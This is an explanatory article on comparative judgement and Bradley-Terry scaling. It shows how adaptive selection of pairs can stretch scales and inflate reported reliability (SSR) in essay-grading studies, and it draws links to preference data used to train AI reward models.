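# Can adaptive selection of comparisons inflate apparent agreement in preference data?

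## Comparisons, scales and three meanings of agreement

Comparative judgement measures quality by asking people which of two things is better, instead of asking them to mark each one. A judge reads two essays, picks the better one and moves on to another pair. A statistical model then turns all the choices into a score for each essay. Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, developed the theory in the 1920s for attributes that have no physical unit, such as the seriousness of crimes or the excellence of handwriting. British exam boards have compared exam scripts this way since 1996, at first to check one board's standards against another's. The method now has a second large use in artificial intelligence, where people choose between two answers from a language model and developers train on the choices.

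Judges can't compare every pair in a large collection. A hundred essays make 4,950 pairs and five hundred make 124,750, but the usual guideline, which *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) repeats, is about ten comparisons per essay. The pairs can be chosen at random or by adaptive pairing, in which software uses the results so far to pick the next pair. Adaptive pairing saves labour, but in essay grading it also raised the reported reliability above the real one. Whether choosing informative pairs has a similar effect on AI preference data depends heavily on what "agreement" means, because people use the word for several different numbers.

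### Why ask for comparisons at all

Two teachers can rank a stack of essays identically and still give them different marks, because one teacher is harsher. Comparing essays removes the effect of this severity, as Bramley (2007) shows in *Paired Comparison Methods*. Suppose a judge's impression of an essay is the essay's real quality, minus the judge's severity, plus some random error. When the same judge compares two essays, the severity is the same in both impressions, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Exam boards also try to remove differences in severity by writing mark schemes, training examiners and adjusting their marks, as Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) point out in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*.

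Only differences in severity cancel, though. If one judge values argument and another values style, they will disagree about some pairs no matter how lenient either is. Bramley says explicitly that the method needs judges who share, to some extent, one idea of what makes a script better.

AI developers also use comparisons because choosing between two finished answers is much easier than writing a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the training method of that name, which adjusts a language model towards answers that people prefer. Developers could instead pay people to write example answers, but good ones are slow and expensive to produce, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer. In one comparison from a public dataset called PRISM, somebody had asked who the South African president was. One system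 answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. *Comparative Separation* (2026) makes a similar case for labelling data in general, because choosing between two items spares annotators the arbitrary points of a rating scale.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item one number, its scale value, and assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their two numbers. If items A and B have scale values a and b, and p is the chance that A wins, then

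logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) ) = a − b

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds of A winning, so the scale is measured in log-odds units, or logits. The difference a − b is the gap between the two items.

Jones and Davies give an invented example in which the work of students A, B and C has scale values of 1.65, −0.72 and 1.54. The gap between A and B is 2.37 logits, so the odds that A wins are nearly 11 to 1, a probability of 0.91. The gap between A and C is only 0.11 logits, so A wins with probability 0.53, which is a near tie.

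Software fits the model by searching for the scale values that make the observed wins and losses most probable. An essay's scale value therefore depends on how often it won and how good its opponents were. If an essay wins every comparison, the data can't show whether it is just above the rest or far above them. Bramley notes that most programs handle this by extrapolating. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding five to every scale value leaves every gap, and so every prediction, the same.

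Developers usually train reward models with the same formula. A reward model is a program that scores answers so that preferred answers score higher. Its scores replace the scale values in the formula, so the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between the two rewards. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons can determine only differences in reward, never its absolute level, which is also true of essay scales. An essay scale has one free number per essay and gives no score for an essay outside it. A reward model instead computes its score from the text, typically using a pretrained language model whose output layer the developers have replaced with one that produces a single number. It can therefore score answers that nobody has compared, and developers can test it on them.

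### Why near ties carry the most information

Some comparisons improve the scale more than others. For a pair whose first item wins with probability p, the information in one comparison is

information = p(1 − p)

The information a comparison gives about the gap is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. An excellent essay will almost certainly beat a poor one whether the gap is 3 logits (p = 0.95) or 4 (p = 0.98), so seeing it win barely helps distinguish the two gaps. The chance of winning changes much faster when the gap is near zero: going from no gap to a gap of one logit raises p from 0.50 to 0.73. Formally, information is the squared slope of p against the gap, divided by the variance of a single win-or-lose result. The slope and the variance are both p(1 − p), so the information is too.

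An item's standard error, the typical size of the error in its scale value, is one divided by the square root of the information summed over all its comparisons. In the invented example, a comparison between A and C adds 0.2491 to that sum, while one between A and B adds 0.0819. The table shows how this affects the amount of judging needed. Its last column treats the opponents' scale values as known, so real studies need somewhat more judging than it shows.

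| Gap (logits) | Chance that the better item wins | Information | Share of maximum | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 100% | 16 |
| 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.224 | 90% | about 18 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 79% | about 20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 42% | about 38 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 18% | about 89 |

The row for 0.67 logits comes from the practice of e-scape, a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, that built the first working system for adaptive comparative judgement. Kimbell (2021) recounts its history in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*. The software aimed for pairs about 0.67 logits apart, where the better portfolio wins at odds of roughly 2 to 1. Judges found such pairs tolerable to decide, and each comparison still carried about 90% of the information in a perfect tie. The curve is flat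 near its top, so avoiding the very closest pairs loses very little information.

### Three things people call agreement

**Reliability of a fitted scale** is the share of the spread in its values that reflects real differences between the items rather than error. In a simulation, the researcher knows the true values and can compute reliability directly as the squared correlation between estimated and true values. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) calls this the benchmark reliability; a plainer name is true reliability. With real essays, nobody knows the true values, so the nearest substitute is to have a second panel of judges compare the same essays and then correlate the two scales. This correlation doesn't need squaring, because both scales contain error. If the two panels measure the same quality equally well and make independent errors, the correlation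 between their scales equals the reliability of either one.

**Annotator agreement** is how often two people choose the same item when they judge the same pair independently. Measuring it doesn't require a scale. If both people follow the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that they agree is p² + (1 − p)², which is the chance that both pick the first item plus the chance that both pick the second. For students A and B in the example, this is 84%. For A and C it is 50%, the level expected by chance, even though the judges and their skill are the same. Annotator agreement therefore depends on the pairs as well as the annotators.

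**Reward-model accuracy** is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Because the labels come from people and are noisy, a reward model usually can't match all of them. On pairs like A and C, even a reward model with exactly the right scale values would match only about 53% of the labels.

One of the three numbers can be high while another is low. A thousand hard comparisons can yield a precise scale even if two judges would often disagree on individual pairs, just as a thousand tosses can reveal a slight bias in a coin. A reward model can also match one annotator's labels very well while a second annotator disagrees with half of them.

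### Scale separation reliability

Most comparative judgement studies report a reliability figure that requires neither true values nor a second panel. This is scale separation reliability, or SSR. Researchers took it over from Rasch measurement, a family of models for test scores with almost the same mathematics as Bradley-Terry. The formula is

SSR = (observed variance − mean squared standard error) / observed variance

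The observed variance is the variance of the estimated scale values. It includes error, because noise spreads the estimates more widely than the items' true values. Subtracting the mean squared standard error, which estimates the error variance, gives an estimate of the true variance. SSR is that estimate divided by the observed variance.

Many reports use an equivalent form. Let G be the true spread (the standard deviation of the true scale values, as estimated) divided by the typical error (the square root of the mean squared standard error). Observed variance is true variance plus error variance, so dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the error variance gives

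SSR = G² / (1 + G²)

Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) set out the full proof in *Scale Separation Reliability*.

For example, in the e-scape trial of 2009, seventeen schools produced 357 design and technology portfolios, each recording about seven hours of studio work. Twenty-eight judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs. The final scale had a standard deviation of almost 3 logits and a typical error of about 0.67 logits. This error in a scale value is unrelated to the 0.67 gap between paired portfolios. Alastair Pollitt, who had brought comparative judgement to the project, reported the ratio of spread to error as 4.45. Squaring this gives 19.8, so the reliability is 19.8 / 20.8, or 0.95. It is not quite clear whether the 4.45 uses the true spread or the observed one, but with the observed spread the formula becomes 1 − 1/4.45², which is also 0.95.

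Researchers commonly accept anything above 0.7, so 0.95 is very high by the usual standards. But at the gap the software aimed for, two judges following the model would have chosen the same portfolio only about 55% of the time, so 0.95 cannot be the rate at which judges agreed.

Every quantity used to calculate SSR comes from a single fit to a single set of comparisons, not from checking one group of judges against another. This includes the standard errors, which the software computes by putting the estimated scale values into the information formula. If one very consistent teacher made every comparison alone, SSR would be high. That would show that this teacher orders essays consistently, but not whether any colleague would order them the same way.

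With non-adaptive pairing, SSR has nonetheless been a fairly good guide to what a second panel would find. Verhavert and colleagues compared it with correlations between groups of judges in 26 sets of assessors and concluded that it works as a measure of inter-rater reliability. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reached the same conclusion from 101 datasets, though they want researchers to raise the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8. These findings describe studies in general, and a single study can differ considerably from them. Where Verhavert and colleagues had separate panels judging the same work, their widest limits allowed SSR to exceed the correlation between panels by about 0.3. In some of Jones and Davies's own studies, SSR passed 0.7 but the correlation did not.

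The guide is also known to fail under some conditions. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* says these include adaptive pairing and judges who hold different views of what is good. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) make the more basic criticism that SSR relies on point estimates and ignores the full uncertainty around them, and they propose a replacement.

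Kimbell describes how far SSR differed in practice from a second panel's verdict. In two studies of mathematics work that used the e-scape software, independent panels judged the same scripts. SSR was around 0.9, and the panels' scales correlated at similar levels, 0.86 and 0.87. When the company behind the software ran the same check on International Baccalaureate theory of knowledge essays, SSR was 0.95, but the two panels' rankings correlated at only 0.64. Either the statistic was too high or the panels had different ideas of a good essay, and we can't tell which from the SSR alone.

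## How adaptive pairing stretches a scale

Adaptive pairing can inflate SSR by spreading essays further apart on the scale than their quality justifies, because SSR is calculated as if the extra spread were real. The extra spread comes from the way the software uses early results to choose later pairs, and it can occur even when the judges do nothing wrong.

### Pollitt's procedure

At the start the software has no data on the essays, so it pairs them at random. In the e-scape version that Kimbell describes, the winner of each pair got a point, and the next rounds paired portfolios with equal points, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After four rounds the portfolios fell into five bands, from no wins to four. The software then fitted the Bradley-Terry model and began choosing pairs by their estimated scale values, aiming for the gap of 0.67 logits. Each time every portfolio had been compared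 once more, the software refitted the scale and chose new pairs. The 2009 trial stopped after 17 rounds.

Later versions became adaptive sooner. Whitehouse and Pollitt report that a better selection algorithm cut the opening rounds from six to four, and then to three in their own study of 564 geography essays.

Pollitt reasoned that if A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, then A would almost certainly beat D, so the software can skip that pair and give judges a closer one. But this inference depends on each of the earlier results being right, and after three or four rounds each result usually rests on a single judgement.

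### How luck chooses the opponents

At the best-fitting scale values, each essay's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If an essay's opponents all have roughly the same value, this happens when its gap to them equals the log-odds of its win rate. So

estimated value ≈ log( win rate / (1 − win rate) ) + average value of opponents

For an essay that wins 60% of its comparisons, the first term is 0.41. Its estimated value is 0.41 if its opponents average 0 and 2.41 if they average +2.

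This is reasonable in principle, since winning 60% of the time against strong essays is more impressive than doing so against average ones. But the opponents' strengths are also estimates, often based on only a handful of judgements, and the software has already used those estimates to decide which essays to pair.

With random pairing the second term matters less. Over enough rounds, the average strength of every essay's opponents is near zero, so differences in win rate account for most of the separation between good essays and poor ones. Adaptive pairing is designed to match each essay with opponents it will beat about half the time, so win rates move towards 50%, the first term shrinks towards zero, and most of the difference between a high estimate and a low one comes from the opponents. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, also observe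 that an essay's win ratio rises far less with its strength under an adaptive schedule.

An average essay may win its first three comparisons by luck. Against equal opponents the chance of this is one in eight, so it would happen to about 70 essays in a batch of 564 equal ones. The software gives such an essay a high estimate and pairs it with other highly rated essays. If it wins half of those comparisons, the first term is zero, but the second keeps its estimate high. The essay was paired with these opponents because of its lucky wins, so their high values amplify the effect of that luck.

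Poor essays can rise in the same way. De Vrindt, Van den Noortgate and Debeer (2022), in *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments*, describe a poor essay whose first few opponents are also poor by chance. It wins several times, gets a high estimate and then meets a good essay. It will probably lose, but because the two essays are far apart in true quality, the result adds little to the final ranking. The software may need several more comparisons to lower the essay's estimate.

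Adaptive pairing was inspired by computer-adaptive tests, which pick harder questions for a student who is doing well. Those tests don't stretch the scale. As Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer explain in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, test developers work out each question's difficulty beforehand, typically from several hundred students, and the difficulty stays fixed. A lucky student will get harder questions, but the luck can't change how hard those questions are. In comparative judgement, both essays in a pair have uncertain values, and each result changes both values. Whitehouse and Pollitt saw it as an advantage that their method needed no bank of pre-tested items. This saves a lot of money, but pre-tested items would also have kept the scale fixed.

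### Long chains of short gaps

Adaptive pairing mostly compares neighbouring items on the scale. The distance from top to bottom is then a sum of many short gaps, and errors in those gaps can add up.

Suppose six essays are ranked and judges have compared only neighbours. In each of the five pairs, the higher-ranked essay won three times for every loss, so each estimated gap is log 3, or about 1.1 logits. The gap between the first essay and the last is therefore about 5.5 logits, and the model predicts that the first would beat the last 99.6% of the time, although no judge has compared the two.

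If each result came from only four comparisons, it would be weak evidence of any gap between two essays. Even when the essays are exactly equal, one of them wins at least three of the four comparisons in 10 cases out of 16. Under random pairing, the errors in a chain of results tend to point in different directions and partly cancel. Adaptive pairing keeps matching winners with winners and losers with losers, so more of the errors point in the same direction.

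Whitehouse and Pollitt's scale for the geography essays ran from an estimated −12.7 logits for the worst essay to 10.5 for the best. Taken literally, the best would beat the worst at odds of about 12 billion to one. The study had only 3,519 comparisons, about 12 per essay, so direct comparisons could not support odds like those. The odds come from adding up gaps along the scale. The essays may well have differed enormously, and the treatment of essays that won or lost nearly everything also affects such extreme values.

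### Eight identical essays

The stretching is easier to see when the items being compared don't differ in quality. Suppose eight essays, A to H, are identical, and judges decide every comparison by flipping a coin. The true scale values are all equal, so their true spread is zero.

In round one, A beats B, C beats D, E beats F, and G beats H. In round two, the winners meet, and A beats C while E beats G. The losers also meet, and B beats D while F beats H. This leaves A and E with two wins, D and H with none, and the other four with one each. In round three, A beats E, C beats F, G beats B, and D beats H.

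However the coins land, three Swiss rounds with eight essays leave one essay with three wins, three with two, three with one and one with none. Random pairing would give the same totals on average, so the Swiss rounds have changed who beat whom, not how spread out the wins are. A beat E, E beat G, G beat B, B beat D and D beat H. These five coin flips form a chain with A at the top and H at the bottom, even though A never met H.

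The twelve results also contain no loop, such as one essay beating a second, the second beating a third and the third beating the first. Loops are evidence that essays are close together, because no strict ranking can explain every result in them. In this kind of tournament, if the software avoids rematches, the chance of getting any loop is 1 in 48. If somebody had fixed the same twelve pairs before the first judgement, coin flips would have produced at least one loop 55% of the time. Verhavert and colleagues make the general point that adaptive pairing reduces the chance of collecting contradictory information.

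Without a loop, the Bradley-Terry model has no finite best fit here, because moving the essays further apart always makes the observed results more probable. Programs usually avoid this problem by adjusting the data slightly. The fitted values below use a common adjustment that counts three wins out of three as 2.7, two as 1.9, one as 1.1 and none as 0.3. The last column applies the same adjustment but assumes every opponent had a value of zero.

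| Essay | Wins | Opponents | Opponents' average fitted value | Fitted value | Value against average opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | B, C, E | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| E | 2 | A, F, G | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | A, D, F | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| G | 2 | B, E, H | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | A, D, G | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| F | 1 | C, E, H | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| D | 1 | B, C, H | −0.9 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
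| H | 0 | D, F, G | −0.7 | −3.2 | −2.2 |

The fitted values have a standard deviation of 1.9 logits, compared with 1.2 in the last column. The wins are the same in both, so the whole difference comes from the choice of opponents. E, C and G each won twice, but their fitted values range from 0.4 to 1.7 because they were paired with different essays. The model gives A a 99.8% chance of beating H, when the correct figure is 50%.

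Later adaptive rounds may not correct this. A's next opponent will probably be another essay with a high estimate, and over several such comparisons A will win about half. The model predicts the same result whether both essays are at +3 or both are at 0, so the results can't show which is right. Comparing A with H a few times would soon reveal the mistake, but an adaptive rule would choose that pair last. The software calculates information from the estimated gap, and a gap of 6.5 logits gives less than 0.002, compared with 0.25 for a near tie.

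### The same likelihood but a different estimator

Whitehouse and Pollitt say one strength of their model is that it can handle missing data even when the missing comparisons aren't a random selection. Hamilton and Tawn give a serious argument for this claim.

The likelihood, which the software maximises, is the probability of the observed data, treated as a function of the unknown scale values. For a series of comparison rounds, the likelihood splits into two factors:

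probability of the data = (probability of the results, given the pairs) × (probability of the pairs, given earlier results)

The first factor in the likelihood is the ordinary Bradley-Terry one, the product of the probabilities of all observed wins. The second is the probability that the software chose the pairs it did. The software uses earlier results to choose but has no access to the true scale values, so given those results, the probability of choosing a particular pair doesn't depend on the true values. The second factor therefore has no effect on which scale values fit best. The same pairs and results give the same fitted scale, whether the schedule was random or adaptive.

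However, the two schedules don't produce the same data sets equally often. An estimator's sampling distribution describes how its estimates would vary if the exercise were repeated many times, and bias is a property of that distribution. Hamilton and Tawn give the example of comparing two strong essays. One has to win, and its estimate rises sharply because it has beaten a strong opponent. Adaptive schedules pair strong essays much more often, so they more often produce the data sets that lead to extreme estimates.

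Hamilton and Tawn compare this to estimating a coin's chance of heads by dividing heads by tosses. The formula is the same whether you toss ten times or stop at the first head, but the rule for collecting the data changes the average estimate. With a fair coin and a fixed number of tosses, the estimate averages 0.5 over many repetitions. If you stop at the first head, it averages 0.69, because half the time you stop after one toss with an estimate of 1, and the low estimates from long runs of tails don't bring the average back down to 0.5.

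In statistics, a feature of the data is ancillary if its probability distribution doesn't depend on the unknown quantities. A random schedule is ancillary because the pairings carry no information about the essays' quality. Analysts can therefore treat the schedule as fixed in advance, as the usual formulas for standard errors and bias do. Under adaptive pairing, only the first round is ancillary. If two essays meet in round ten, that suggests they are similar, because the software paired them using earlier results that depended on their quality. The usual formulas, however, still treat the schedule as fixed.

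To measure the bias, Hamilton and Tawn simulated assessments of 100 items over 20 rounds, with a true standard deviation of 2 logits. They ran each pairing schedule 1,000 times for each of three quality distributions with different shapes. With random pairing, all four fitting methods they tried kept the bias small. With Swiss pairing, all four tended to put strong items too high and weak items too low, though one method did so much less than the others. Swiss pairing uses only win totals, so Pollitt's full procedure, which matches items more closely, could be expected to produce more bias.

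With enough comparisons the problem should fade, because the essays' win rates would eventually settle at the right values. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove a result like this for a Bayesian version of the model, provided the software keeps choosing some pairs at random. But this guarantee applies as the number of comparisons grows without limit, and a typical essay gets between ten and twenty.

### How the stretch gets into SSR

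SSR has no separate term for variance that the schedule created, so the formula attributes to the essays any spread that the standard errors don't account for.

Suppose the true variance is 1 and the mean squared error is 0.5. The observed variance is then 1.5, and SSR is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Now suppose the schedule doubles every estimated scale value, which quadruples the observed variance to 6. The reported errors need not grow, because the software keeps choosing pairs that look close on the stretched scale. If the reported mean squared error stays at 0.5, SSR becomes (6 − 0.5)/6, or 0.92. True reliability is still 0.67, because doubling every estimate doesn't change the estimates' correlation with the true values.

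Real stretching is less uniform than this, and Verhavert and colleagues accept that adaptive pairing may genuinely reduce standard errors while artificially increasing the standard deviation. They suggest that the stretching may not matter much if a school only wants to rank its students, except that a high SSR will make people trust the ranking more than they should. It matters more if the school uses the scale values as marks, because the method pushes students' values away from the average.

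The reported standard errors can also be too small, because the software calculates the information in each comparison from estimated scores. When two essays have equal estimates, it calculates the information as 0.25. If the estimates are equal only by chance and the true gap is 2 logits, the information is only 0.105.

For the eight identical essays, the correct SSR is zero, and the estimate is still only about 0.1 after three rounds because the typical standard error is as large as 1.8 logits. But standard errors fall steadily as near ties accumulate. After sixteen near ties, an essay's standard error is down to 0.5 logits, and an observed standard deviation of only 1.1 logits then gives an SSR of 0.8. Identical essays can therefore look like a reliable scale if even part of the early spread survives. Bramley and Wheadon (2015) obtained SSR values above 0.8 from random data in *The reliability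 of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*.

### What makes it worse

Having few comparisons per essay is one cause of the stretching. An early win rate is a very rough measure, and every adaptive choice based on it carries the error forward. Kimbell reports simulations by the e-scape software's developers in which SSR was too high in roughly the first ten rounds under every set of conditions. A shorter opening phase makes misleading win rates more likely, since an average essay is eight times as likely to win all of its first three comparisons as all of its first six.

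Sparse data can stretch a scale even without adaptive pairing, and adaptive pairing adds to the problem. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* simulated random pairs and found that the estimated variance was often too high when there were few comparisons, especially with small sets of items that differed little. With 30 identical items, SSR was too high until each item had about 25 comparisons.

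The inflation is also worse when discrimination between essays is weak, either because the essays are similar or because the judges are inconsistent. The model can't distinguish these causes. Scale values are in logits, so if judges often pick the worse essay, the true gaps on the scale are small, however different the essays look to an expert. Kimbell gives a standard deviation of 1.9 to 2.5 logits as typical of inexperienced judges and 6.6 as typical of experts. In the developers' simulations, adaptive pairing biased SSR when judges were inconsistent and worked best when they discriminated well.

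The approximate formula shows why. Suppose an essay with a true value of 0 has risen by luck to a level where its opponents have estimates of +2. If those opponents really are at +2, the essay will win only about 12% of its comparisons. The log-odds of 12% are −2, so its estimate falls back to about 0, its true value. But if the opponents are also average essays that got lucky, it wins half its comparisons and stays at +2. Early mistakes can therefore be corrected when real differences are large, because some opponents near the top are truly better. When real differences are small, most of the essays near the top are there by luck, so comparing them with one another leaves their estimates too high.

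Last, the observed variance depends directly on how the program handles essays that have won or lost every comparison. Unpenalised maximum likelihood, which fits the data without pulling the estimates inwards, gives these essays infinite values, so the program needs a rule for replacing them with finite ones. Pollitt's program added two dummy essays, one that won everything and one that lost everything. Whitehouse and Pollitt found that the main alternative gave higher values and higher standard errors, though by the end the two sets of values correlated at 0.99. Stretching a scale doesn't change its correlation with another, so that figure can't show which scale had the right width. Hamilton and Tawn complain that published studies are "frustratingly unclear" about which adjustment they used, if any, so readers can't tell how much of a reported spread comes from the fitting method.

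## What the essay-grading studies found

The first large adaptive studies reported very high reliability, 0.95 for the e-scape portfolios and 0.97 for the geography essays in Whitehouse and Pollitt's study. In the latter, 23 teachers and examiners judged 564 essays. Supporters of the method repeatedly claimed it was more reliable than ordinary marking and needed far fewer comparisons than random pairing.

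The geography result is surprising because each essay had only about 12 comparisons. A meta-analysis of 49 comparative judgement studies, which Kinnear and colleagues cite, found that 10 to 14 comparisons per essay give an SSR of about 0.70 and that 0.90 requires 26 to 37. Better-chosen pairs can explain only part of the difference. Even if all 12 comparisons were between evenly matched essays, an essay's standard error would be almost 0.6 logits. For an SSR of 0.97 to be accurate with errors of that size, the essays' scale values would need a standard deviation of more than 3 logits, which means an essay one standard deviation above average would beat an average essay at least 95% of the time.

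### The argument over realistic spreads

In 2015, Tom Bramley of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment and Chris Wheadon of the comparative judgement company No More Marking challenged the early claims with simulations. They got SSR values above 0.8 from random data, so a high SSR doesn't prove that the judges agreed. This result doesn't show how much of e-scape's 0.95 was inflation, because the e-scape judges weren't guessing.

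Pollitt replied the same year. According to Hamilton and Tawn, he objected that the simulations didn't represent real data. For his own simulations, he needed a realistic figure for how much the items truly differ, which he took from earlier adaptive studies. The choice mattered a great deal because adaptive pairing inflates SSR much less when the true differences are large.

Bramley and his colleague Sylvia Vitello answered that this reasoning was circular, because the critics suspected that the spreads in the earlier adaptive studies were themselves inflated. If adaptive pairing had stretched a true spread of 1.5 logits to more than 3, a simulation that started from 3 logits would have the stretched spread built in as the true one, and so would show little inflation.

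Pollitt still had a point that random data are an extreme case. In discussions with Kimbell in 2020, Bramley said he thought a standard deviation of 1.9 logits was realistic, which is well above zero but also well below the 3 logits or more that the geography result requires. More simulations couldn't settle the matter, because their results depended on the spread each side assumed. Settling it required scaling the same real essays with and without adaptive pairing.

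### The same 150 essays, paired two ways

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, did this with 150 essays from a 2014 exam paper in GCSE English Language, which students in England take at 16. Each essay was a diary entry or blog post of around 500 words. All the judges were examiners for the exam board.

Hamilton and Tawn, who later reanalysed the data, describe three separate exercises:

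- **Adaptive pairing.** Eighteen examiners judged all 150 essays. The software began with random pairs and moved gradually towards the most informative ones, a different rule from the Swiss rounds of e-scape.
- **All against all.** The same panel compared 20 of the essays in every possible pairing. The plan was for 19 examiners to judge ten pairs each, which covers all 190 pairs. One examiner dropped out. The researchers excluded another, who often disagreed with the rest and had spent an average of one second on each judgement. That left 17 comparisons per essay.
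- **Random pairing.** Sixteen other examiners judged all 150 essays. They also judged three selected pairs many times over, and Hamilton and Tawn count these extra judgements only in the combined data.

The two main exercises involved similar amounts of judging but produced very different scales.

| | Adaptive | Random | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 | 31.3 |
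| Standard deviation of scale values (logits) | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Chance that an essay one standard deviation above average beats an average one | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| Reported SSR | 0.97 | 0.72 | below 0.97 |

Both exercises used the same 150 essays, and SSR is meant to allow for error, so they should give about the same estimate of the true spread. Multiplying the observed standard deviation by the square root of SSR gives 1.5 logits for random pairing and 4.6 for adaptive pairing, so at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

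The adaptive panel might have been more consistent than the other one. Consistent judges do produce a wider scale in logits, and the panels had no members in common. This is why the all-against-all exercise matters so much. The adaptive panel made those judgements too, but no software chose the pairs, so that scale had no adaptive stretching in it. The 20 essays therefore showed how far adaptive pairing had stretched the scale. After correcting for this, Vitello and Bramley put the reliability of the adaptive scale at 0.84 instead of 0.97. (Their conference abstract gave 0.82, and 0.70 for random pairing. The journal article has 0.84 and 0.72.)

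The correction is larger than it looks from the fall in SSR from 0.97 to 0.84, because SSR changes little near the top of its range even when the width of the scale changes a lot. An SSR of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 4.65 implies a typical error of about 0.8 logits. If the error stays the same, an SSR of 0.84 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 logits, so the adaptive scale was more than twice as wide as it should have been.

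A reliability of 0.97 was unattainable in any case. If the essays' true standard deviation was about 1.5 logits, 14.4 comparisons per essay, all between equally good essays, would give a reliability of about 0.89, and no way of choosing the pairs could do much better. As another sign of trouble, Hamilton and Tawn point out that SSR was higher for the adaptive data alone than for all the data together. The combined data had more than twice as many comparisons per essay, which should have raised reliability.

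One weakness of the experiment is that the correction to 0.84 is based on 20 essays. Hamilton and Tawn also attribute part of the 4.65 to how the scale was fitted, apparently without a penalty to limit extreme values. And 0.84 is still well above the 0.72 for random pairing, a difference too large for one extra comparison per essay to explain. The difference could be a real benefit of choosing informative pairs, but the adaptive panel may also have been more consistent, or the correction may not have removed all the inflation.

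### Checking the scales against other marks

Vitello and Bramley compared the adaptive and random scales with the marks that the Principal Examiner, the senior examiner for the exam paper, had given to the same essays and to a different essay by each student. The random scale correlated slightly better with these marks, whereas the adaptive scale should have predicted students' other results better if adaptive pairing had really made it much more reliable.

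In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher extended the check to the students' English Language coursework, which teachers had marked, and to their whole English Literature GCSE. They had coursework results for 128 students and Literature results for 121. They could also compare the two scales with ordinary marking, because 17 other examiners had marked all 150 essays for an earlier study.

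| How the essay was scored | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with Literature | Examiner time per essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive pairing | 0.51 | 0.58 | 25 minutes |
| Random pairing | 0.57 | 0.61 | 23 minutes |
| One examiner's mark | 0.48 | 0.54 | 7 minutes |
| One examiner's mark, adjusted for severity | 0.51 | 0.58 | 7 minutes |
| Average mark of 17 examiners | 0.66 | 0.74 | 119 minutes |

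Random error lowers a scale's correlations with other measures, multiplying them by the square root of the scale's reliability. If the reported reliabilities of 0.97 for the adaptive scale and 0.72 for the random one were both right, and both scales measured the same quality, the adaptive scale's correlations should be about 16% higher than the random scale's, or roughly 0.66 and 0.71. The adaptive correlations were 0.51 and 0.58.

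With so few students, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, so the random scale's slightly higher correlations may be due to chance. Chance is a much weaker explanation for why the adaptive scores' correlations were 0.13 to 0.15 lower than an SSR of 0.97 predicts. Benton and Gallacher call it "simply not credible" that reliability could improve so much with no gain in prediction. The corrected figure of 0.84 predicts correlations of about 0.62 and 0.66, which are still higher than the observed ones, but by amounts that could be due to chance.

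The SSR for random pairing, 0.72, seems more accurate. Scores from random pairing correlated at 0.80 with the average mark of the 17 examiners. A scale with a reliability of 0.72 would have correlated at 0.85 with that average if the average had contained no error and had measured exactly the same quality. The two correlations are close, so 0.72 looks about right.

These results also undermine the claim that adaptive judging is better than ordinary marking. Scores from adaptive judging predicted other results only about as well as one examiner's marks did after Benton and Gallacher adjusted the marks for severity. The judging also took more than three times as long as they estimated marking would take, based on examiners' reports of their own speed.

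Benton and Gallacher also tried replacing the judges' choices with marks. For each pair in the random exercise, they picked as the winner the essay with the higher mark from one of the 17 examiners, using a different examiner for each judge. The resulting scores predicted other results about as well as scores from the real comparisons did. They concluded that the benefit of comparative judgement comes from combining many judgements of each essay in a statistical model, and that putting two essays side by side adds nothing by itself. They warned that this was one study of one kind of essay.

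### Second panels and an agreement

In the GCSE experiment, only one panel judged adaptively. In the two-panel studies described earlier, SSR exceeded the correlation between the panels by about 0.04 for mathematics work but by 0.31 for the theory of knowledge essays. All of these studies used the e-scape software, so the algorithm alone can't explain the difference.

The panels' scales for the theory of knowledge essays correlated at 0.64. If the SSR of 0.95 was right for each panel, their ideas of a good essay correlated at only about 0.67 (0.64 divided by 0.95). If the panels had exactly the same idea of a good essay, each scale's reliability was only 0.64 and the rest of the SSR was inflation. The truth is probably somewhere in between. If inflation was about 0.13, as in the GCSE experiment, the panels' ideas would correlate at 0.78 (0.64 divided by 0.82). Nobody can work out from these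 numbers how much of the gap between 0.95 and 0.64 was inflation and how much was disagreement between the panels, because the theory of knowledge study had no counterpart to the all-against-all exercise.

The company behind the software investigated, and Kimbell reports that its researchers and Bramley came to agree that the original algorithm had inflated SSR, especially in early rounds and with inexpert judges. According to Hamilton and Tawn, the company then made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking stopped looking into an adaptive scheme of its own.

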